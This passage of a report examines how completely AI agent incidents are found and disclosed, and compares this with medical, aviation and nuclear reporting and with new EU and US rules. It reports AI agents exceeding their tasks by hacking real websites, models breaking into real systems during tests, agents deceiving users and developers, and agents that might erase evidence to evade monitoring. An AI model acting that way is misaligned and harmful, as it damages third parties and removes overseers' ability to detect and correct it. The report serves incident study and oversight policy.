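The date of OpenAI's list matters just as much. Suppose the overlap is really 30, and OpenAI reads the outsiders' report and adds the 25 websites it had missed. Its list grows to 85 and now includes everything the outsiders found. The formula then gives 85 × 55/55 = 85, which implies that nothing remains to be found, although the original lists implied another 25 websites. Transluce acted responsibly in telling OpenAI about some of its finds before publishing them, but an estimate would therefore have to use a copy of OpenAI's list from before Transluce told it.

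Wrong attribution, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If 10 of the outsiders' 55 websites had been visited only by other companies' agents, OpenAI could never have found them in its own logs. Removing those 10 would lower the estimate from 110 to 90.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a match. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited SEC.gov, Investor.gov and Census.gov. Transluce listed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs the first two, and the Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau. This could be one, two or three matches, depending on whether someone counts websites, agencies or departments and whether Transluce's Commerce finds involved the census site. The Australian cases are also hard to match. Transluce thought its find probably overlapped with the prime minister's announcement, but the confirmed breach had a different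 date and target.

Even if the lists were perfect, the estimate would be too low if both sides were better at finding the same kind of case. This is likely, because publicity about urlquery.net would have led OpenAI to search its own logs for that address. Both sides would find it hard to detect an agent that attacked a website directly and wrote little about it.

Someone with access to both lists could count the matches without publishing any names. Transluce agreed in November to a six-week project with staff working at OpenAI, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's alignment evaluations, not of its incident search. The project gives Transluce access that it lacked in September, and a closer relationship with the company it had been investigating from outside.

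### One supplier and four announcements

A testing company can know about an incident before the public and sometimes before the developer. Irregular, the company whose exercises had mistakenly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, also tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from all four developers broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular says that the breaches were all part of the same issue and that it told the developers in late July.

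The public heard about the incidents separately over seven weeks. Anthropic published its first three on 30 July, and Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Throughout August, anyone relying on public announcements would have thought Google's models were unaffected. A joint statement by Irregular's customers could have prevented this error without further investigation.

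The number of incidents is unclear, because there was one if we count by cause but four if we count by developer. Anthropic counts four of its own, and Google's three systems could be one incident or three. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's cases go back to January, so the faulty arrangement seems to have lasted for months.

The four cases share a cause, one misconfigured test environment, so they are better treated as a single piece of evidence about how often suppliers make such mistakes. They still provide several pieces of evidence about what models do when a supplier makes one, because models from four developers used the resulting internet access to attack real systems. Constantin argues that four independent failures would reveal something about the models' capabilities, but that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of supplier management. This goes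 too far, because the shared cause explains why the models had internet access but not why they used it for attacks. Anthropic first described its own incidents mainly as operational failures and later withdrew that view.

A shared supplier also makes incidents easier to find. Once one customer finds a breach in a supplier's exercise, the others can search a small, well-defined set of transcripts. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its cybersecurity tests in July. A warning from Irregular after the first breach, in January, could have prompted the same search half a year earlier.

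### Evaluators with access to the runs

The UK's AI Security Institute designs its own tests and keeps the transcripts, so it is much better placed to find incidents than someone searching web archives. It found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs in July, the only outside result described here that has a denominator. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 4% to 15%. Repeated runs of similar tasks are probably correlated, which would make the interval wider.

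METR collects cases from several such sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue with 44 entries as of June 2026. It includes cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

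The entries come from four sources:

| Source | Entries |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

The second and third rows cover public documents, which METR searched with a language-model agent. METR included every individual case in them that the developer had described in enough detail. Anthropic's models appear seven times as often as OpenAI's among the public cases, mostly because Anthropic had published more. A company that described its incidents less fully would look safer in the catalogue. Thirteen of Anthropic's 21 cases involve a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

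The entries from METR's own tests are also a selection. METR classed more than 100 solutions as cheating, and the most interesting were chosen in a quick review. The catalogue is useful for studying how agents misbehave, but it doesn't show how often they do so, even in METR's own tests.

METR notes that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if developers had applied it. This is true of the 44 cases, but it is weak evidence about others, because a case in which an agent erased the evidence would be among the least likely to reach METR. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

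In Manifold Security's ledger of 59 incidents, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure is 70 days. As a security company, Manifold has a commercial interest in showing that such incidents are common and slow to surface, though the cases in the table of web traces took even longer. The median also combines the time taken to find an incident with the time taken to publish it, and these delays have different remedies. The Australian government waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach but made it public within another two weeks. Better log searches could have shortened the 84 days only if OpenAI did not yet know about the breach; if it already knew, a faster decision to notify the government would have helped.

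### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover harms such as deepfakes, faulty medical advice and biased decisions, a much wider range than the catalogues of agent behaviour. Both depend mainly on news reports. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group those about the same event into one entry. The OECD monitor uses software to find articles, group them and classify the events.

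The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Without a denominator, this 55% increase doesn't show whether AI became more harmful.

The totals of the two collections also can't be compared directly, because the collections define an incident differently. The OECD would classify the failed attack on the Department of Education as a hazard, since officials found no effect on the website or its databases. The AI Incident Database could list it as an incident if an editor judged that harm had nearly occurred. The four announcements about Irregular could become one entry or four in either collection.

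Entries differ in scale, as the self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues classified showed. Counting entries therefore gives a large failure at a company the same weight as one false answer to one user. Mengesha and colleagues' framework can make entries more useful by recording the kind of harm and the number of people affected, but it can't add events that no article described.

Some harms are unlikely ever to become news. If a program wrongly rejects a job application, the applicant may not know a program was involved. If a billing assistant slightly overcharges 10,000 customers, the total loss may be large, but each customer has little reason to call a journalist. Companies can settle complaints confidentially, and an agent's mistake inside a company may never affect anyone who would talk about it. Near misses are even harder to find through the news because there is no victim. Anthropic's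 models had broken into real organisations by January 2026, but a news-based database could not have included any of those cases before July.

What counts as newsworthy also changes. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a single failed probe of a government website would probably not have interested many newspapers, but in September several reported such probes. As readers get used to these stories, journalists may report fewer of them even if agents make just as many attempts.

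News reports can also introduce errors into a database. Nolan writes that Transluce connected the attacks on Data USA and the Australian health institute to the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Transluce's report connects them to the wiki agents, which are probably a different group, according to collusion.wiki. A database that relied on the news article would attribute the attacks to the wrong incident, and an analyst who used it to count groups of agents would find one too few.

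Comparing the two databases would not show how many incidents went unreported. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur, journalists report 200 of them, and each database independently includes half of those, so that each has 100 incidents and 50 are in both. Capture-recapture then gives an estimate of 100 × 100/50 = 200, which is the number that journalists reported and a fifth of the number that occurred. To estimate the other 800, an analyst would need a second source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records, customer complaints or a developer's logs.

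### New places to search

A single well-documented case can establish that a type of hazard exists, even if nobody knows how common it is. The agents that Transluce traced were looking up ordinary facts, such as school statistics and medicine prices, and tried hacking when they couldn't get the data otherwise. If the attribution to AI agents is right, these three failed attempts show that the risk isn't limited to cybersecurity tasks. The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches in Irregular's exercises couldn't show this, because they all happened during cybersecurity tests, where the agents' task was to hack something.

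This changes which records a developer would search. Anthropic limited its first review in July to cybersecurity tests, and a review with that scope would have missed every hacking attempt in the table above. A developer that had read Transluce's report would include web research tasks from the start.

Incidents found by outsiders also give a minimum for the total. If Asymmetric's attributions are correct, OpenAI's agents targeted at least 55 websites between March and September. We can't calculate a rate per research task, because the number of tasks the agents carried out in that time isn't public. The number of requests can't be used instead, because agents may have sent most of the 200,000 requests to the Department of Education to answer the same question about school counsellors.

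## How complete incident reporting is in medicine, drug safety and aviation

Nobody knows how many AI incidents occur, so nobody can calculate what share is reported. Medical researchers can estimate this share for hospitals, because a patient's record often contains traces of an injury even if nobody reported it. They search a sample of records thoroughly and check how many of the injuries they find also appear in the hospital's reporting system. The estimate is too high if the search misses injuries that staff also didn't report.

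### Harm that hospital staff did not report

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. They were drawn from about a million such patients insured by Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Medical coders and nurses picked out 420 cases with signs of possible harm, such as a diagnosis that was not present on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians reviewed these and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

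The inspectors described each event to the hospital and asked whether its reporting systems had captured it. Hospitals gave answers for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them (14%).

Staff were no better at reporting severe harm, having reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. They reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, whereas a catheter infection develops over days. Whether staff report an event may therefore depend more on how easily they recognise it than on how serious it is.

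Hospital administrators gave the inspectors these reasons why staff had not reported the other events:

| Reason | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report such events but did not this time | 25% |
| Staff saw no error | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The harm was slight, or staff had put it right | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's list of reportable events | 9% |
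| Such events happen often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient had left | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

These explanations came from administrators, and the staff might have given others. If staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the hospitals would have captured 38% of all events. Urging staff to follow their usual practice could not have raised that share further, because they probably didn't regard the other 62% as reportable. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not disclosing its agents' takeover of the German wiki.

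The 14% could be too low because the hospitals were looking for reports about two years old and may have lost some or withheld some for fear of lawsuits. It could also be too high because the physicians could find only harm that had left traces in the records.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeats the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, they had failed to capture 49% of these, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. They had definitely captured the remaining 94 events (35%).

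The second study's much higher figure is not directly comparable with the 14%, because it also includes events that hospitals found through other forms of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and live monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at searching for harm without their staff reporting any more of it.

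Few of the same 266 events reached the authorities. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traced what happened to the 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals reported five of those 15, or about 2% of the 266 known harm events. Hospitals voluntarily reported another seven events to outside bodies.

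Some failures to report came from disagreements over definitions. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Two other unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of residents' falls that led to major injury and hospitalization.

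### Searching records for triggers

Reading every patient's record in full would take too long, so reviewers look for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong. For example, if a patient on a blood thinner receives the antidote, the reviewer checks whether the patient was bleeding. Other triggers include abnormal laboratory results and orders to stop a medicine. Nurses or pharmacists usually do the first search, and a physician then decides whether medical care caused any harm.

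The method resembles developers' searches of AI transcripts, which also start with a quick filter. Many medical triggers are signs that staff treated a harm, so they appear even if nobody thought an error had occurred. A developer could look for similar signs of repair in its logs, such as a user restoring a deleted file or an administrator cancelling an access key.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three methods of identifying harmed patients, using the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals: the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, a trigger review, and a program that looks for certain diagnosis codes. At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team separately read everything available on the same patients, and the researchers calculated how many of the harmed patients each method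 had identified.

| Method | Events found | Events that ended in death | Harmed patients identified in the separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger review | 354 | 4 | 94.9% |
| Diagnosis codes | 35 | 4 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 393 | 8 | |

The "ten times" in the title fits the comparison with diagnosis codes, but the trigger review found almost 90 times as many events as the voluntary reports did.

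The counts in each column add up to the totals, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. If no two methods found the same event, the trigger review found 90% of all events but missed half of those that ended in death. Eight deaths are too few for a firm conclusion, but a high overall detection rate does not guarantee a high rate for the worst events.

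Even the thorough check could not reveal harm that nobody had written down, so the true detection rates are probably lower. All the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study.

Voluntary reports accounted for 1% of the events in this study, compared with 14% in the first US inspection, where inspectors also accepted entries in specialised systems such as infection-tracking logs. A 2016 review concluded that voluntary reports contain about 4% of the events that trigger reviews find, according to *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*.

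Triggers can also miss most harmful drug events. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* describes a test in which two experts found 34 such events in the records of 16 patients. Triggers pointed to only ten of them (29%), and the experts found the other 24 by reading the rest of the record. The 29% is not directly comparable with the 94.9% above, which counts a patient with several events as identified if the reviewers found any one of them.

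### How far the reviewers agree

Two reviewers will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each find harm in a third of the records and agree on 85% of them. Chance alone would make them agree on about 56%, because both would say "harm" for 11% of records and "no harm" for 44%. Kappa is then about 0.66. The Estonian paper cites a systematic review of the trigger tool that found a similar average kappa, 0.65, with reviewers agreeing on 83% to 94% of judgements.

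Individual studies differ widely from the average. In the study of older patients, the kappa between different reviewers was only 0.24, with a confidence interval that included zero. When the same two experts reviewed 25 records again a year later, the kappa between their earlier and later judgements was 0.74. *Automated Fall Detection Algorithm With Global Trigger Tool, Incident Reports* reports much higher values of 0.96 and 0.98 among three reviewers, two nurses and a physician, who had prepared with a handbook and online training. The nurses had also practised on 15 patient records and discussed five of them with the physician. Such training can make reviewers more consistent, but it may also lead them to overlook the same things.

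Reviewers find it harder to agree on whether harm was preventable than on whether it occurred. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that the detection of harm was reproducible but judgements of preventability were not. Published estimates of the preventable share of harmful events reflect this difficulty, ranging from 6% to 83% in studies cited by *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*. AI developers could have similar trouble with questions such as whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule.

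Percent agreement is especially misleading when incidents are rare. If two reviewers each flag a random 1% of transcripts, they will agree on about 98% of them, because both leave almost everything unflagged. A developer that reports 98% agreement between a language model and a person may have shown nothing about the model's ability to find incidents. The developer should also report how many transcripts both flagged and how many only one flagged.

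### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators depend heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the side effects found by a more intensive search. The studies used widely varying methods and covered both hospitals and general practices. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

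This range makes it hard to estimate the total number of cases from the number of reports. If people report 6% of cases, 100 reports represent about 1,700 cases. The same 100 reports would represent about 560 cases at a reporting rate of 18%, and 5,000 at 2%.

General practitioners seemed to report serious reactions more often than reactions overall. In five studies of general practices, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%. In nineteen studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

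Later figures also vary, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In veterinary medicine, *'Call to arms' about sector's low drug reaction report rate* (Webb, 2024) describes a search of more than 10,000 animal records that found about 800 suspected reactions, around 90% of them unreported.

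Even so, a scheme that receives reports of only 6% of events can find a much larger share of the types of event. If a new medicine causes a distinctive skin reaction in 100 people, and each case independently has a 6% chance of being reported, the regulator has a 99.8% chance of receiving at least one report and a 94% chance of receiving at least three. Three reports of an unusual reaction may be enough to start an investigation.

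Doctors' reports work less well when the side effect looks like an ordinary illness. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people have heart attacks without taking any painkiller, so a doctor with one such patient had little reason to suspect the drug. Reports about AI probably have the same weakness. An engineer will recognise a break-in at another company as unusual, but nobody can tell from one mediocre answer that a new model gives slightly worse medical advice than the old one.

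### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System also accepts reports from air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

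Reporters give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof that the report was filed. They warn airlines or the FAA about urgent hazards and add many of the anonymized reports to a public database.

The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still find the pilot at fault. But it will generally waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the pilot had not committed another violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

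These rules address the fear of punishment, which the hospital administrators' list barely mentions, but they also influence which events pilots report. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has more reason to file a report if a controller may have noticed than if nobody did. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem gives only a minimum for how often it occurs.

### Flight recorders

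Many airlines also collect data from recorders on every flight. A program checks hundreds of measurements against fixed limits and flags, for example, a landing approach that was too fast or a descent that was too steep. This flight-data monitoring does not depend on pilots noticing an event or being willing to report it. The airline knows how many flights it recorded, so it can calculate the rate of flagged events per flight.

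An airline that has both flight recorder data and pilot reports can use one to check the other. In an invented example, the recorders find 2,000 approaches above the speed limit in 100,000 flights, a rate of 2%, and pilots reported 60 of them, or 3%. The airline can't assume that pilots report 3% of other types of event. They might report half of the instructions they mishear, and the recorders would miss every case in which the aircraft stayed within its limits.

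Flight recorders reveal a narrower range of hazards than pilots' reports, because somebody has to choose in advance the limits that will flag a flight. A pilot can report that two airports have confusingly similar radio frequencies, a hazard that no limit on airspeed would reveal. Recorders also show what the aircraft did but rarely why, so airlines often arrange for a trusted intermediary to contact the crew about a flagged flight without giving their names to managers.

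A NASA survey in the early 2000s provided another check on voluntary reports. Interviewers telephoned about 24,000 pilots and asked them about recent events. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the survey suggested at least twice as many near collisions, runway incidents and bird strikes as other government monitoring systems showed. Part of the difference could be because several pilots described the same event, or because pilots misremembered when events happened. NASA had at first refused to release the data, partly out of concern for public confidence in the airlines.

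### Whether near misses predict accidents

Both aviation methods mostly collect events that harmed nobody, on the assumption that these contain information about accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave a famous version of this idea in 1931. He wrote that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers have often concluded that they can prevent major injuries by reducing minor events. Later researchers could not find Heinrich's original records, so nobody can check how he arrived at the ratio.

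A single ratio is unlikely to hold across different kinds of event. The hospital events that Classen and colleagues found already differ widely:

| Type of event | All events | Events in the three most severe categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 150 | 4 | 38 to 1 |
| Surgery and other procedures | 109 | 16 | 7 to 1 |
| Infections caught in hospital | 72 | 5 | 14 to 1 |
| All types | 393 | 33 | 12 to 1 |

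If the hospitals had halved medication events at every level of severity, total events would have fallen by 19% but severe events by only 6%. A manager who watched only the total would have overestimated the reduction in severe events.

BP relied heavily on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005. But measures that prevent slips and cuts do little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel, which is what led to the explosion.

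Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang studied US airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more reported incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths, and if anything had a lower one. This doesn't prove that incidents are harmless, because airlines whose staff report more may learn more from their mistakes, and fatal crashes are so rare that chance has a large effect on the comparison.

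Near misses are more useful for finding causes than for predicting the number of accidents. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses on British railways with those of events that led to damage, injury or death. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between the two groups. A near miss and an accident can have the same cause if only luck or a last safeguard separates them, as with the two airliners near Washington.

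### Precursors of nuclear accidents

Because near misses differ, nuclear engineers estimate how close each one came to disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only about 9% power when the event began, and the operators recognised the problem after about 20 minutes. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also faced a stuck valve and misleading instruments. They left the valve open for over two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

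The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since run a programme that analyses such precursors. For each event, analysts treat the failures that happened as certain and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They count an event as a precursor if the resulting probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

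In a simplified invented example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other generator would fail 5% of the time, a steam-driven cooling pump 5% of the time, and attempts to restore outside power in time would fail in 10% of cases. If these failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025

or 1 in 4,000. Forty such events would correspond to 0.01 expected accidents, whereas thousands of trivial events might add almost nothing. The estimate depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the first generator failed because of contaminated fuel, the second might have a 50% chance of failing too, which would raise the probability to 1 in 400.

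The method also covers only sequences that the analysts have included in their model of the plant. A near miss can reveal a sequence they left out, which they can then add to the model and look for at other plants. The calculation gives no probability for hazards that have never happened and that no one has thought of.

### What carries over to AI

Staff at AI developers have many of the same reasons not to report incidents as nurses and pilots. They may think an agent's strange action is normal, assume that a colleague will report it, or fear for their careers. Protection from punishment helps only with that fear. The hospital studies suggest that developers also need to tell staff what counts as an incident, with examples that include harmless and familiar behaviour.

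Developers also have automatic records, which are richer in some ways than flight data because they include text as well as actions. Developers could copy the hospital inspections by having people read a random sample of transcripts and check which of the incidents had reached the company's reporting system. This would work for common failures. About a quarter of the Medicare patients in the inspectors' samples had suffered harm, so fewer than 800 patients were enough to find about 300 events. In the Anthropic review that found its first three break-ins, only one run in 23,500 involved an incident. At that rate, a sample of 780 would have about a 3% chance of containing such a run, and a developer would need about 7 million transcripts to find 300 of them. For rare incidents, developers have to use triggers or planted cases instead.

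Aircraft designs change slowly, so a report about a confusing cockpit display can remain useful for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and an incident involving the old model may then be a poor guide to how the new one behaves. Hazards outside the model can last longer, as the open internet connection in Irregular's exercises did.

Airlines can count incidents per flight, but for an AI agent the unit could be a task, a session or a single action. Two flights also usually have different crews, whereas thousands of copies of the same model can make the same mistake on the same day, so a thousand reports may contain little more information about its causes than one. Immunity gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes, but it gives none to an AI agent working alone, which has no career to protect and may not recognise its mistake. An engineer reading the log months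 later may be the first person to learn of the event.

Precursor analysis would be useful for ranking AI near misses, because a rejected purchase of office chairs deserves less attention than a blocked attempt to delete a hospital's database. Developers can describe which safeguards stopped an agent and which remained, but they have rarely measured how often those safeguards fail, and the failures may not be independent. A monitor based on the same model as the agent could accept the false explanation that misled the agent. Multiplying the two failure rates would then make the near miss look much safer than it was.

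## Reporting rules and near-miss schemes for AI developers

Rules for reporting incidents involving general-purpose AI are much newer than those for airlines and hospitals, which took decades to develop. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted rules that require companies to report such incidents. China's 2023 regulation covers illegal content, while the EU's rules and later American state laws cover serious harm. All of these rules mostly leave out near misses.

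### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. They will have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. This duty would have started in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

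Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, which has applied since August 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

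- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates are then due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

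The code covers a model's whole life cycle, including training and internal use. It does not require developers to report a near miss on its own, but a report of a serious incident should mention any related near misses that the developer's monitoring has revealed.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

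- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its internal parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

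A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the last item on the list can apply when nobody has suffered harm.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can report incidents to the office too.

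New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI regulation in other states and abroad. But state laws may not last, because a presidential order of December 2025 discourages states from regulating AI.

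| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, from January 2027 |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Near misses without other harm | No | Only some deception of the developer | Largely as in California |
| Training, testing and internal use | Yes, if the harm is serious | Yes, with an exception for deception tests | Largely as in California |

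Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law for defining its scope by training cost. A small model can also do damage if it controls an agent with many permissions, so they would consider a model's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also want reports from companies further along the supply chain, because a developer can't see what happens when others download its model and run it on their own computers.

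### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

Under SB 53's list, Californian officials could place the Hugging Face breach below the threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the item on deceiving the developer could have applied. The agents had used an unapproved message board, but the law would also have required evidence that they deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

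OpenAI notified the EU. The code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits the event better than serious harm to property, for which the agents' access to limited private data is weak evidence. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible, the deadline would have been 25 July. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards or routine sharing of the lessons with other companies.

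An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a lower threshold and would have required a report within 72 hours if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested or because important controls failed. The breach might well have met that threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, considers this a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

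In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably some failed attacks. It would not cover the visa applications or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the models used public forms and did not bypass any security controls.

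Requiring monitoring would also address a weakness in all the deadlines, which start only when a developer learns of an incident. Anthropic's earliest known breach happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Even if the breach had met California's threshold, a report in late August would have been on time, and a developer that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report.

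### OpenAI's procedure for staff reports

Since the laws cover so few events, most of what the public has learned from developers comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its disclosure procedure and first six reports on 16 September 2026. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company's safety and alignment teams review each case that an employee flags. They aim to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, have no fixed target.

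OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, which is a looser test than any of the legal thresholds. But it can delay publishing details for legal or security reasons.

Under the procedure, staff don't have to decide for themselves whether an event is serious enough to report, which addresses one problem that the hospital studies found. But the final decision stays inside the company, and the procedure gives an employee no further step if senior leadership disagrees. The most serious cases are also likely to involve other organisations, so they may have no deadline.

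The targets can't shorten the time before someone flags a case. In the oldest of the six incidents, in October 2025, a model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service without asking the user. The incident became public about 11 months later.

### Plans of the US government

After Anthropic told the federal government about the visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on 9 October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

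Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted a charter at its first meeting on 15 October. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says the process should give the government early warnings and systematic notifications of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The White House said the members discussed no new laws or rules.

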